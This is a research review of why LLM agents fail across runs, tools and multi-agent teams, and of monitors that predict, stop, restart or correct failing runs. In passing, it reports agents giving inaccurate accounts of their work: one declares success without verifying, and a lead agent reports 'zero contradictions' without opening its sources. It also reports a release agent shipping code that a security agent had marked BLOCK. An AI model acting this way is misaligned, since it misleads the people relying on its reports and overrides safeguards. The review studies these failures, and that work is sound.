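Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task in the Agent S3 scaffold. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so roughly four tasks in ten had both outcomes. They removed possible sources of variation one at a time, rather than recording the step at which successful and failed runs diverged.

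Random word choice explains only part of the variation between runs. Three small models still gave varying results when they chose the most likely output at every step. OpenCUA solved 25.9% of tasks on average but only 18.0% in all three runs. The remaining variation probably comes from the environment, such as a page loading more slowly on one attempt.

Some runs fail when the agent's interpretation of the request doesn't match what the checker tests. One task asks for a "note" on a slide, which could be a comment or a speaker note. Kimi K2.5 added a comment, but the checker tests for a speaker note. Another task asks the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off dimming, but the checker tests a different setting, the delay before the screen counts as idle. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the requests to spell out what the checkers test. The share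 of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi.

The rewriting sometimes made tasks easier as well as clearer. One task asks the agent to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using data from Google Scholar. The new version included the URL of his profile, so the agent no longer had to search for it, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

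Runs may also differ in the method the agent uses. With the clearer requests, the researchers gave each agent a plan based on its earlier attempts and refined the plan once. GPT-5's three-out-of-three rate rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers call varying strategies a key driver of unreliability, but only GPT-5's results support this clearly.

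If the reading and the method matter this much, many runs of the same task probably diverge early, before most of the clicking. OSWorld tasks run in virtual machines, so a researcher could test this by saving the whole machine after each step and restarting runs from those points.

### What the three counts have in common

The table regroups the causes from the three studies of failed runs as closely as their definitions allow.

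| | Dong and colleagues | Xue and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating without progress | 45.9% | 11.5% | up to 41.7%, all runs that exhausted the budget |
| Stopping or failing to check | 9.8% | 30.4% | up to 58.3%, all wrong declarations |
| Missing the right control | 7.4% | 11.9% | not separated |
| Lacking knowledge, or misreading or violating the task | 18.9% | 44.0% | not separated |

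Repetition and unchecked completion occur in all three, but their shares vary too much for the table to show which is more common. In DevicesWorld the two groups add up to 100% because every failed run either exhausts its budget or ends when the agent stops.

An agent might type a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, not look at it again and declare success. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the error is whatever produced the figure, perhaps a missed requirement. Xue and colleagues could call the same run premature termination, because the agent declared success without verifying the result. Li and colleagues would count it as a wrong declaration of completion, in the subcategory of wrong content. So the gap between 9.8% and 30.4% may be due more to how the papers label errors than to how the agents fail.

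Grounding errors are easier to compare, because Dong and colleagues and Xue and colleagues define them in almost the same way. They were the deciding cause of 7.4% of failures in one study and 11.9% in the other, although the agents, applications and step limits differed. Both figures exclude runs in which an agent missed a control and then repeated the same click until it ran out of steps.

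## Which errors make tool-using and multi-agent systems fail?

An agent that works through tools can't misclick a button, and a tool either accepts a call or returns an error. These runs therefore tend to fail because the agent misunderstands what the user wanted or what a tool's reply meant.

Some of these systems have one agent and others have several. In tau-bench's retail tasks, one agent uses tools to cancel orders, exchange items or change addresses for a simulated customer, and must follow a written company policy. GPT-4o attempted 115 of these tasks once each and failed 39. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator divides a question among agents that browse the web, read files and run code. The 170 failed runs that Barke and colleagues labelled include runs from tau-bench and Magentic-One. They also include runs by Flash, whose specialised agents follow a fixed troubleshooting guide for cloud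 incidents, and a mixture from two collections of multi-agent runs.

### Nine kinds of decisive error

Barke and colleagues assigned one of nine categories to the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest error from which the agent didn't recover. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in each category.

| Category | What goes wrong | tau-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | MAST and Who&When mixture (45) |
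|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread result | The agent draws a wrong conclusion from its own tool output or another agent's | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Plan not followed | It skips or adds steps although the plan is right | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Underspecified request | It lacks a detail that it needed to ask for | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented information | It relies on a fact that appears in no source | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
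| Misunderstood goal | It plans for something the user didn't want | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Blocked access | A safety policy, login page or CAPTCHA stops it | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System fault | A tool or service is unreachable | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Unsupported request | No available tool can do what the user asks | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Invalid call | The agent sends a malformed request to a tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

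In about half of the tau-bench failures (19 of 39), the request was underspecified or the agent misunderstood the goal. These are the misread goals discussed earlier. Magentic-One has no underspecified requests, probably because its tasks are benchmark questions written to have a single answer.

Misread results are the largest category overall, with 52 of the 170 runs. This category includes misreading another agent's output, so the table doesn't show how many of these errors happened when one agent handed work to another.

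The samples are too small to rank the categories reliably. The 33.3% for underspecified requests on tau-bench represents 13 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 49%. If the annotators had labeled three of those runs as misread results, misread results would be the largest category instead. The settings also differ in their tasks and scaffolds, so the differences between columns can't be attributed to the type of system alone.

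Some of these patterns probably carry over to newer models. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5, on four tool-use and simulated-environment benchmarks. It groups errors into acting and planning, monitoring progress, and judging the outcome, and found that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. This supports the general kinds of error, but not the percentages in the table.

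### Why invalid calls rarely decide a run

Only one of the 170 runs failed because of an invalid call. A malformed call usually produces a message that identifies the problem, such as a missing field, and the agent can correct it at the next step, whereas a well-formed call based on a false belief returns a normal-looking result. This fits the idea that agents can repair errors they can see with little effort.

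It is weak evidence for that idea, however, because agents may simply have made few invalid calls. Barke and colleagues marked 52 errors, including repaired ones, in the 39 tau-bench runs. Each run has one decisive error, so at most 13 of the 52 could be invalid calls that the agent repaired or that did no harm. The maximum is also 13 for Flash, which has 55 errors in 42 runs. Agents may have repaired many more invalid calls in runs that passed, but the sample contains only failures.

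A visible error can also make a run fail if the agent has no way around it. The checklist counts an error as blocked access or a system fault only if there is an explicit signal, such as a CAPTCHA or a timeout. These two categories decided the outcome of 18 of the 170 runs, and nine of the 18 were Magentic-One runs with blocked access.

Small models can also fail to follow the required format. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for multi-agent methods, examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a language model must first "recruit" a set number of agents by listing them in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the model, format errors accounted for between 22% and 57% of wrong outcomes on three sets of questions, and those runs produced no final answer. *MASLab* presents this as an outlier. Still, rejecting a malformed list helps only if the scaffold lets the model try again.

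### What MAST counts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of 14 error types, which the paper calls failure modes. Experts developed it by reading 150 runs. OpenAI's o1 then applied it to 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, using models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Group | Error type | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
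| System design (44.2%) | Repeats a step | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task | 11.8% |
| | Loses conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
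| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checks wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checks partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all labels, not of runs. A run can have several labels, and MAST doesn't record which of those errors decided the outcome.

If an orchestrator drops a requirement from the task, a browsing agent repeats the same search, and no agent checks the answer, the run would get three MAST labels. Across a hundred such runs, each error type would account for a third of the labels, even if the dropped requirement caused every failure. Step repetition, the most common type in MAST, is especially likely to be a symptom rather than the cause of a failure. In the terminal runs described earlier, many agents repeated themselves only after the run could no longer succeed.

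Barke and colleagues used AgentRx to choose one decisive error in each of 1,022 MAST runs. Not following the plan was the most common category overall, and invalid calls were prominent in some frameworks, unlike in the 170 runs that people labelled. These automatic labels are uncertain because the MAST runs had no human labels of decisive errors to check them against. On the tau-bench runs where people blamed an underspecified request, AgentRx's judge never chose that category, so it may have missed such cases in the MAST runs too.

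The 32.3% for misalignment between agents may also overstate the errors specific to multi-agent systems, because it includes errors that an agent working alone can make, such as acting against its own reasoning or drifting away from the task. Only two types, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, strictly require a second agent, and they make up 2.7% of the labels. But MAST has no separate type for a false statement that one agent makes and another accepts, so it may undercount errors that spread this way.

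*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST's error types to compare successful and failed runs of its own agents, and concluded that verification errors strongly predict failure. Much of that link follows from the definitions, since an agent can wrongly approve an answer only if the answer is wrong. The paper's error frequencies are also nearly identical to MAST's, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement.

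### Errors that pass between agents

An agent that misreads a tool's output still has the original output in its record, but another agent usually receives only the conclusion, which makes the error harder to detect. If a browsing agent misreads a price of 180 euros as 18 and reports "18", the orchestrator has nothing to compare it with, even if it is the stronger model.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in its own container for a different person or organisation and could reach the others only by message. The paper reports no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent received website text from another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets,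 zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

False statements about what an agent can do spread in the same way. One agent's built-in browser was switched off, so it reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages with a shell script. Shekkizhar and colleagues observed that after such a report, the other agents agree that the information is unavailable and no agent tries again.

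Their finding of zero checks depends partly on the method. Automated tagging did much of the analysis, with people verifying the important cases, so some checks could have been missed. In many scenarios only one agent had the documents or web access, so the others could not have checked its claims directly. Teams that share a workspace have more opportunity to check. Shekkizhar and colleagues say their results concern which errors occur, not how often.

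Agents can also fail because one doesn't share information that another needs. In a run that Cemri and colleagues describe, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor and tried the email address anyway, so the login failed.

Withheld information accounts for under 1% of MAST's labels, but an agent can also miss information because it never asks. In the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents contacted others mostly when the task named the documents those others held. In one legal task, the final report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although an agent the lead had never contacted held it. Other lead agents submitted their work before the replies arrived, and this became more common as teams grew.

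Even when an agent receives the information, it may not change what it does. In a software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped the code anyway. The release agent had the authority to release, and the security agent's message could not stop it.

A checking agent can mistakenly approve a wrong result. Cemri and colleagues describe ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company. Its checker approved a chess program that compiled but didn't work properly, because the checker never tested the program against the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case in a forecasting pipeline, where later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found any substantial evidence.

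### Does a second agent repair errors or spread them?

A second agent can correct a wrong result, but it can also reject a right one. Let $e$ be the share of results that are wrong, $d$ the chance that a checker rejects a wrong result, and $f$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If every rejection turns a wrong result into a right one or the reverse, the checker helps only when

$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$

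If 20% of results are wrong and a checker catches half of them, it fixes 10 results in every 100. If it also rejects 15% of the right ones, it spoils 12, and the team does worse than the first agent alone. As the first agent improves, the checker must reject a smaller share of right results to be useful. If only 5% of results are wrong and the checker still catches half of them, it must reject fewer than about 2.6% of the right ones.

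*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case of the second kind, in which agents criticised one another's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared. The case involved a single question, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

In some runs, one agent repairs another's error. In the Magentic-One run described earlier, WebSurfer failed to read a document, so the orchestrator gave the work to FileSurfer, which then made the error that caused the run to fail. Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer roles raised its success on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. Such a check can catch a program that compiles but does the wrong thing.

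*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) gives controlled evidence on where the error has to be repaired. In its game, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone. Each agent has its own small classifier, which estimates the chance of success from the agent's uncertainty when it names a suspect. A low estimate triggers a reset. The table shows the results with Qwen-2.5-72B.

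| What happens when a classifier triggers | Games solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Only the uncertain agent repeats its step | 56.6% | 20.1 |
| The shared conversation restarts, at most once for each agent's classifier | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| The shared conversation restarts, at most twice for each agent's classifier | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| The conversation restarts, but a poor classifier chooses when | 62.0% | 30.6 |

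Repeating one agent's step didn't help, and the drop of three points is small enough to be chance. Restarting the conversation raised success by 10 to 12 points, but a restart in this game means starting again from the beginning, so part of the gain could come from having another attempt. Using the poor classifier also gave the agents extra attempts and took almost as many turns, but it raised success by only two points, so the timing of the reset also matters.

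In a review of 50 resets with Llama-3.1-70B, one agent had given the other false information in 48% of cases. This suggests that the shared conversation matters because repeating the uncertain agent's step leaves the false statement there, and the agent receiving it can't look at the suspects to check. The review covers only moments that the classifier selected, so it doesn't show how often false information causes failures in the game.

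In the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, checks worked when the rules of the exchange required them. For example, an automatic comparison of two agents' results returned "FAIL" with the size of the difference, so the agents didn't have to decide whether to trust each other. Adding agents was less useful. Across 180 contract negotiations, teams of four scored lower than teams of two, whichever models played the buyer and seller.

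## Can a failing run be recognised in time to stop or restart it?

In the suspect-guessing game, classifiers restarted the conversation while the agents could still win. An operator of a long-running agent needs a similar warning and must decide how to respond. Stopping the run saves money but never solves the task. Restarting gives the agent another chance but throws away its work so far. Sending a correction keeps the work but may push a run that was going well off course. The operator can also let several runs finish and choose one. A false alarm does different harm in each case, so a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps.

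### The restart rule

Shen and colleagues compare the prefix value $V(h_t)$, which they measure with repeated restarts, with the value of starting again. Let $R(x,b)$ be the probability that a fresh run on task $x$ passes within $b$ steps. If the agent has used $t$ of its $B$ steps, it should restart when

$R(x, B-t) > V(h_t)$

They ask for a margin of at least 0.10 and call the first step that meets it the *restart point*.

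In the matplotlib run, step 6 makes restarting a better choice than continuing. After step 5, continuing succeeded 28% of the time, while one of eight fresh runs with about the same budget passed (13%), so the agent should continue. After the file search at step 6, continuing never succeeded, so the agent should restart, although it will probably fail again. In the scikit-learn run, restarting after step 19 raises the chance of success from about zero to seven in eight.

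Of the 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, 30 had a restart point, on average at step 7. Shen and colleagues gave the agent eight fresh attempts for each of the 30, limiting each attempt to the steps left at the restart point. The agent passed 39% of these 240 attempts. The predicted pass rate for restarting was 45%, and the estimated rate for continuing the original runs was 26%.

The prediction was probably too high because the rule selects steps where the estimate of $R$ happens to be high or the estimate of $V$ happens to be low. The same bias affects the 26%, which appears to come from the measurements that selected the restart points. The true chance of success from continuing is therefore probably higher than 26%, and the gain from restarting is probably smaller than 13 points.

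### What the policy comparison assumes

Shen and colleagues also calculated what different restart policies would achieve on the 21 tasks that the agent passed two to six times in eight attempts. Without restarts, the agent passes 44% of its runs on these tasks.

| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| At the largest-drop step | 0.56 |
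| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| At the step OpenAI o3 marks as the first mistake | 0.41 |
| At the step GPT-6.1 Sol marks | 0.40 |
| At the step GPT-6 Astra marks | 0.37 |
| At the step GPT-5.5 marks | 0.36 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 |

The comparison favours the measured policies. Since the value curves exist only for failed runs, Shen and colleagues assume that these policies never restart a run that would have passed. But they assume that each judge restarts successful runs as often as it marked a mistake in the ten successful runs it read, which was eight times out of ten for the two GPT-6 judges.

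Under the fixed rule, every run is restarted after step 10, and the fresh run of 90 steps passes about 37% of the time. If an operator could apply this rule only to runs that were going to fail, expected success would rise to roughly 60%, more than with the measured restart points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which runs will fail, and finding the right step adds little.

The judges' results support the same conclusion. Each time a GPT-6 judge restarts a successful run, expected success falls by 0.46, so GPT-6.1 Sol's false alarms lower success by about 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.16. Its overall loss is only 0.04, so its restarts of failing runs must have added about 0.12, nearly as much as the measured restart points did.

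The operator of a live system doesn't know which runs will fail and can't measure the curves. One curve takes hundreds of restarts, each scored with the hidden tests. An operator who had those tests could run the agent until one attempt passed. Estimating $R$ also requires earlier attempts at the same task.

Restarts help less when the agent is weak. For Qwen3.5-9B, restarting at the measured points gained only 0.05, because a fresh run by that model rarely succeeds within the steps that remain.

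### Reading a run while it is in progress

Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a terminal run, without knowing the outcome, and judge whether the run had already passed its lock-in step. They tested it on 2,659 such extracts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor was right 82% of the time when it flagged a run as locked in, but it missed most locked-in runs. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. It wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of early extracts from successful runs.

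| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

Knowing the requirements helps most when the agent has neglected one, since its commands can look sensible to a reader who doesn't know what the user asked for. An operator would normally have the task text, so the 28.8% figure is more relevant.

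The median warning came at the lock-in step itself, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures earlier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it lacks foresight, but they asked it whether the run *had* locked in, so even a perfect monitor would have given no advance warning, and every early flag counts as an error under the labels. The result doesn't show how well the model would forecast failure if asked to. The low recall is a more serious problem, although the labels probably also contribute to it. Annotators place the lock-in after reading the whole run, and the opening of a run that never recovers may look just like that of one that does.

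### Stopping a run to save money

Trained monitors catch more failing runs. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, the same agent that Shen and colleagues studied. Their monitor, FailFast, reads the problem report and the last eight steps, and starts making decisions after step 20. The developer chooses what share of otherwise successful runs the monitor may stop by mistake. The table compares its results on SWE-bench Verified with those of a rule based only on the number of steps taken.

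| Successful runs it may stop | Failing runs stopped | Alarms that are correct | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 69.7% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

*AgentStop* (2026) relies on signals such as the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. When Wang and colleagues adapted it to check every step, it saved 12.5% at the strictest setting. Without further training, FailFast also saved 16.0% on runs by Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model that doesn't reveal those probabilities.

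Some of the saved tokens come from runs that would have passed. At the strictest setting, the agent's success rate falls from 66.6% to about 63.4%, and the tokens used per solved task fall by about 16%. At the loosest setting, tokens per solved task fall by a third, but the success rate drops to about half. The loosest setting might suit someone with thousands of optional bug reports, but not someone with one urgent report.

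Other methods make a similar trade-off. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent's own model predicts that it can't finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's internal activations at several early steps and sets the thresholds so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 90%, passes every check. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops benchmark runs once the outcome is statistically clear. Nobody needs the benchmark tasks solved, so a false alarm only makes the score less accurate.

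A monitor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 224 of Qwen3.6-27B's 380 failed runs were on 28 tasks it never passed. A monitor that recognised those tasks from their descriptions would catch 59% of all failures with no false alarms, without using any steps from the runs. FailFast seems to rely partly on recognising hard tasks. At the strictest setting, it caught 30.5% of failing runs with the recent steps in its input, and still caught 22.8% when Wang and colleagues removed them.

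*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so that a predictor can't score well just by recognising hard tasks. Recognising a hopeless task is useful to an operator who only wants to save money, but it doesn't help with restarting, because a fresh attempt will fail too.

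### What an interruption costs

Let $f$ be the share of runs that would fail if left alone. A monitor interrupts a share $a$ of those runs, and the interruption rescues a share $r$ of the ones it reaches. It also interrupts a share $b$ of the runs that would have passed, and a share $d$ of those then fail. The success rate changes by

$f\,a\,r - (1-f)\,b\,d$

Wang and colleagues measured how often restarting helps or harms a run, using five runs of 100 test tasks and giving each restarted agent a fresh step budget. With FailFast at its loosest setting, restarting Qwen3.6-27B from scratch rescued 20.2% of the interrupted runs that would have failed, but caused 27.5% of those that would have passed to fail. The rescues added 4.6 percentage points to the success rate and the new failures removed 4.4, so it rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%.

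This is much less than the 13-point gain that Shen and colleagues calculated for the same agent and benchmark. Their gain applies only to the 14% of tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Averaged over all tasks, it would be about two points, before accounting for any false alarms.

RestartSmart, the second half of the system, did better by keeping some of the old work. The agent in the new run doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it can inspect the old code changes and apply or ignore them. Wang and colleagues passed on only the code because they had noticed that a written summary of the old run made the agent stick to its earlier reasoning. RestartSmart turned 28.9% of the interrupted failing runs into passes and lost only 8.8% of the interrupted runs that would have passed. The success rate rose to 71.8%.

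Some of that improvement comes from interrupting less abruptly. After an alarm, RestartSmart lets the old run continue to its next edit, then waits until five steps pass without another edit. A run that was about to succeed may finish its fix in that time, and the new run can then adopt it. When Wang and colleagues stopped the old run at the alarm instead, 18.8% of the runs that would have passed were lost, up from 8.8%. Waiting also uses more tokens. RestartSmart used 43.8% more than a single ordinary run, while restarting from scratch used 18.2% more, so the comparison doesn't show which works better for the same number of tokens.

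### Will the agent repair the error by itself?

An agent that is about to fix its own mistake doesn't need to be interrupted. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, at the step where an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. It combines classifiers trained on past repairs with a language model's assessment of how difficult the error is for this agent.

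They compared it with simply asking the language model and with four existing monitors, adapted to the new question. *AgentForesight* (2026) decides at each step of a multi-agent run whether to raise an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns from records of past runs to predict that a task will fail. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) detects failures and helps the agent recover from them. Wink looks for misbehaviour in coding agents and suggests corrections. The table gives Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for repaired and unrepaired errors.

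| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoF | 73.5% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Language model alone | 68.8% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
| Sentry, adapted | 61.1% | 72.9% | 50.8% |
| AgentForesight, adapted | 61.5% | 68.9% | 47.8% |
| PrefixGuard, adapted | 58.6% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Wink, adapted | 66.3% | 66.1% | 41.6% |

The four monitors were built for different purposes, so the ranking is little evidence of how well each does its original job. ReCoF's lead is also uncertain, because the percentages imply that the test set contains only 18 unrepaired errors by Kimi K2.5. ReCoF caught about 11 of them and the language model alone caught eight.

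Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 120 of the errors in the test set and left 53 unrepaired. An operator who stepped in at every error would interrupt 67 repairs that the model would have made itself. With ReCoF, the operator would step in about 57 times, about 17 of them unnecessarily, and would miss about 13 errors that needed help. These figures assume that the operator already knows an error has occurred, since Duan and colleagues gave ReCoF the steps that annotators had marked. A live system would first have to find the errors. Duan and colleagues also didn't intervene in any runs, so the test doesn't show whether the help would have worked.

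### Correcting the agent during the run

Ji and colleagues tested interventions using a system called Sentry. When the agent issues an invalid action, Sentry prompts it for a valid one. When the agent repeats itself or reasons without evidence, Sentry diagnoses the problem and adds advice to the agent's context, including up to five lessons from earlier repairs. It then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers.

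Researchers continued runs from 200 points where Sentry had decided to give advice, once with the advice and once without. Agents repaired the error in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was better with the advice in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and worse in 25. Two continuations from the same point often differ by chance, so the advice probably didn't cause all 99 differences, but a gap this wide is strong evidence that it helped overall. Sentry's own checker, which uses the same model as the agent, judged whether the error was repaired. People agreed with its judgements in 81.8% of the cases they reviewed.

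In tests by Ji and colleagues on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent's average score was 0.170 without help and 0.468 with the full system, which used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. When they removed the check that decides whether the agent needs help, the score fell to 0.136.

Those results come mainly from Qwen3.5-9B, which solved only 20% of the study's software tasks unaided. Corrections can do more harm to stronger agents, because more of their runs would have succeeded anyway. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 sends feedback to a coding agent during its run. The feedback raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found the same pattern across several models and benchmarks. Corrections consistently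 hurt agents that usually succeed, and gained at most one to three points for agents that usually fail. The paper recommends estimating $r$ and $d$ before relying on the monitor, by running a small pilot to measure how often corrections rescue or disrupt a particular agent's runs.

### Choosing among finished runs

Selecting from completed runs avoids the drawbacks of interrupting them, because every run finishes. Rahman and colleagues used Scout, the small model they had trained on first-mistake labels, to score several runs of each task, and kept the one it rated most likely to be correct.

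On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout chose from a pool of five runs for each of the 89 tasks. Its choices passed 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of about seven or eight tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same pool, reached 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three runs per task, Scout reached 78.0%. That is 2.4 points above a single run by Claude Opus 4.6 (75.6%) and 1.2 points above one by Gemini 3.5 Flash (76.8%).

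Most of Scout's training runs were on terminal tasks, which may partly explain the larger gain on Terminal-Bench. On BixBench, which Scout never saw in training, choosing among 16 runs per task raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Scout ranks the runs by its estimate of how likely each one is to be correct, which doesn't require finding a run's decisive error. These gains therefore measure how well it recognises good work, not how well it locates mistakes.

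An operator pays for every run in the pool, which on Terminal-Bench comes to about five times the cost of a single attempt. Each run also needs its own copy of the environment, which is easy to provide for a code repository but not for an agent that sends emails or makes payments. Selection can't help with a task the agent fails on every attempt, and the extra runs are wasted on a task it always solves.
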